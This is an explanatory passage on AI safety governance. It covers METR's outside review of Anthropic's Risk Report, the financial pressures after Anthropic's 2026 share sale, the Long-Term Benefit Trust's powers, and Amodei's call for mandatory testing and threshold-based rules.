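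The METR review is still some evidence that outsiders can make a difference. METR was free to reach its own conclusions, and Anthropic told investors within five days of publication that it was treating the threshold as reached. The timing doesn't prove that METR caused the change. Mowshowitz also reports that METR questioned the method of Anthropic's Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low, which is more useful than Anthropic's conclusion alone.

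Financial incentives make developers' assessments of their own models harder to trust. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, raising \$81.3 billion, and legal experts quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) said that commercial pressure could affect decisions such as delaying a risky model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's mission, appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors. It can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. But the seven founders can dissolve the Trust if a majority of voting shareholders agree. So far investors have not obviously punished Anthropic for caution, since its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, though one day's price is weak evidence.

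The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reported that, at the stock market launch, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that Anthropic's systems are safe. The company's prospectus was more careful, warning investors that there could be "no assurance" that Anthropic would correctly identify which capabilities require restriction. The warning more accurately describes what a capability class can offer, and securities law gave Anthropic a strong reason to include it.

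Eleven days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, for evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access, and for rules that block the training or deployment of a model that reaches certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such rules would also apply to competitors, which would address Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. Until they exist, the company decides under both frameworks whether to move a model to a higher class, even if an evaluator concludes that its current class is too low.
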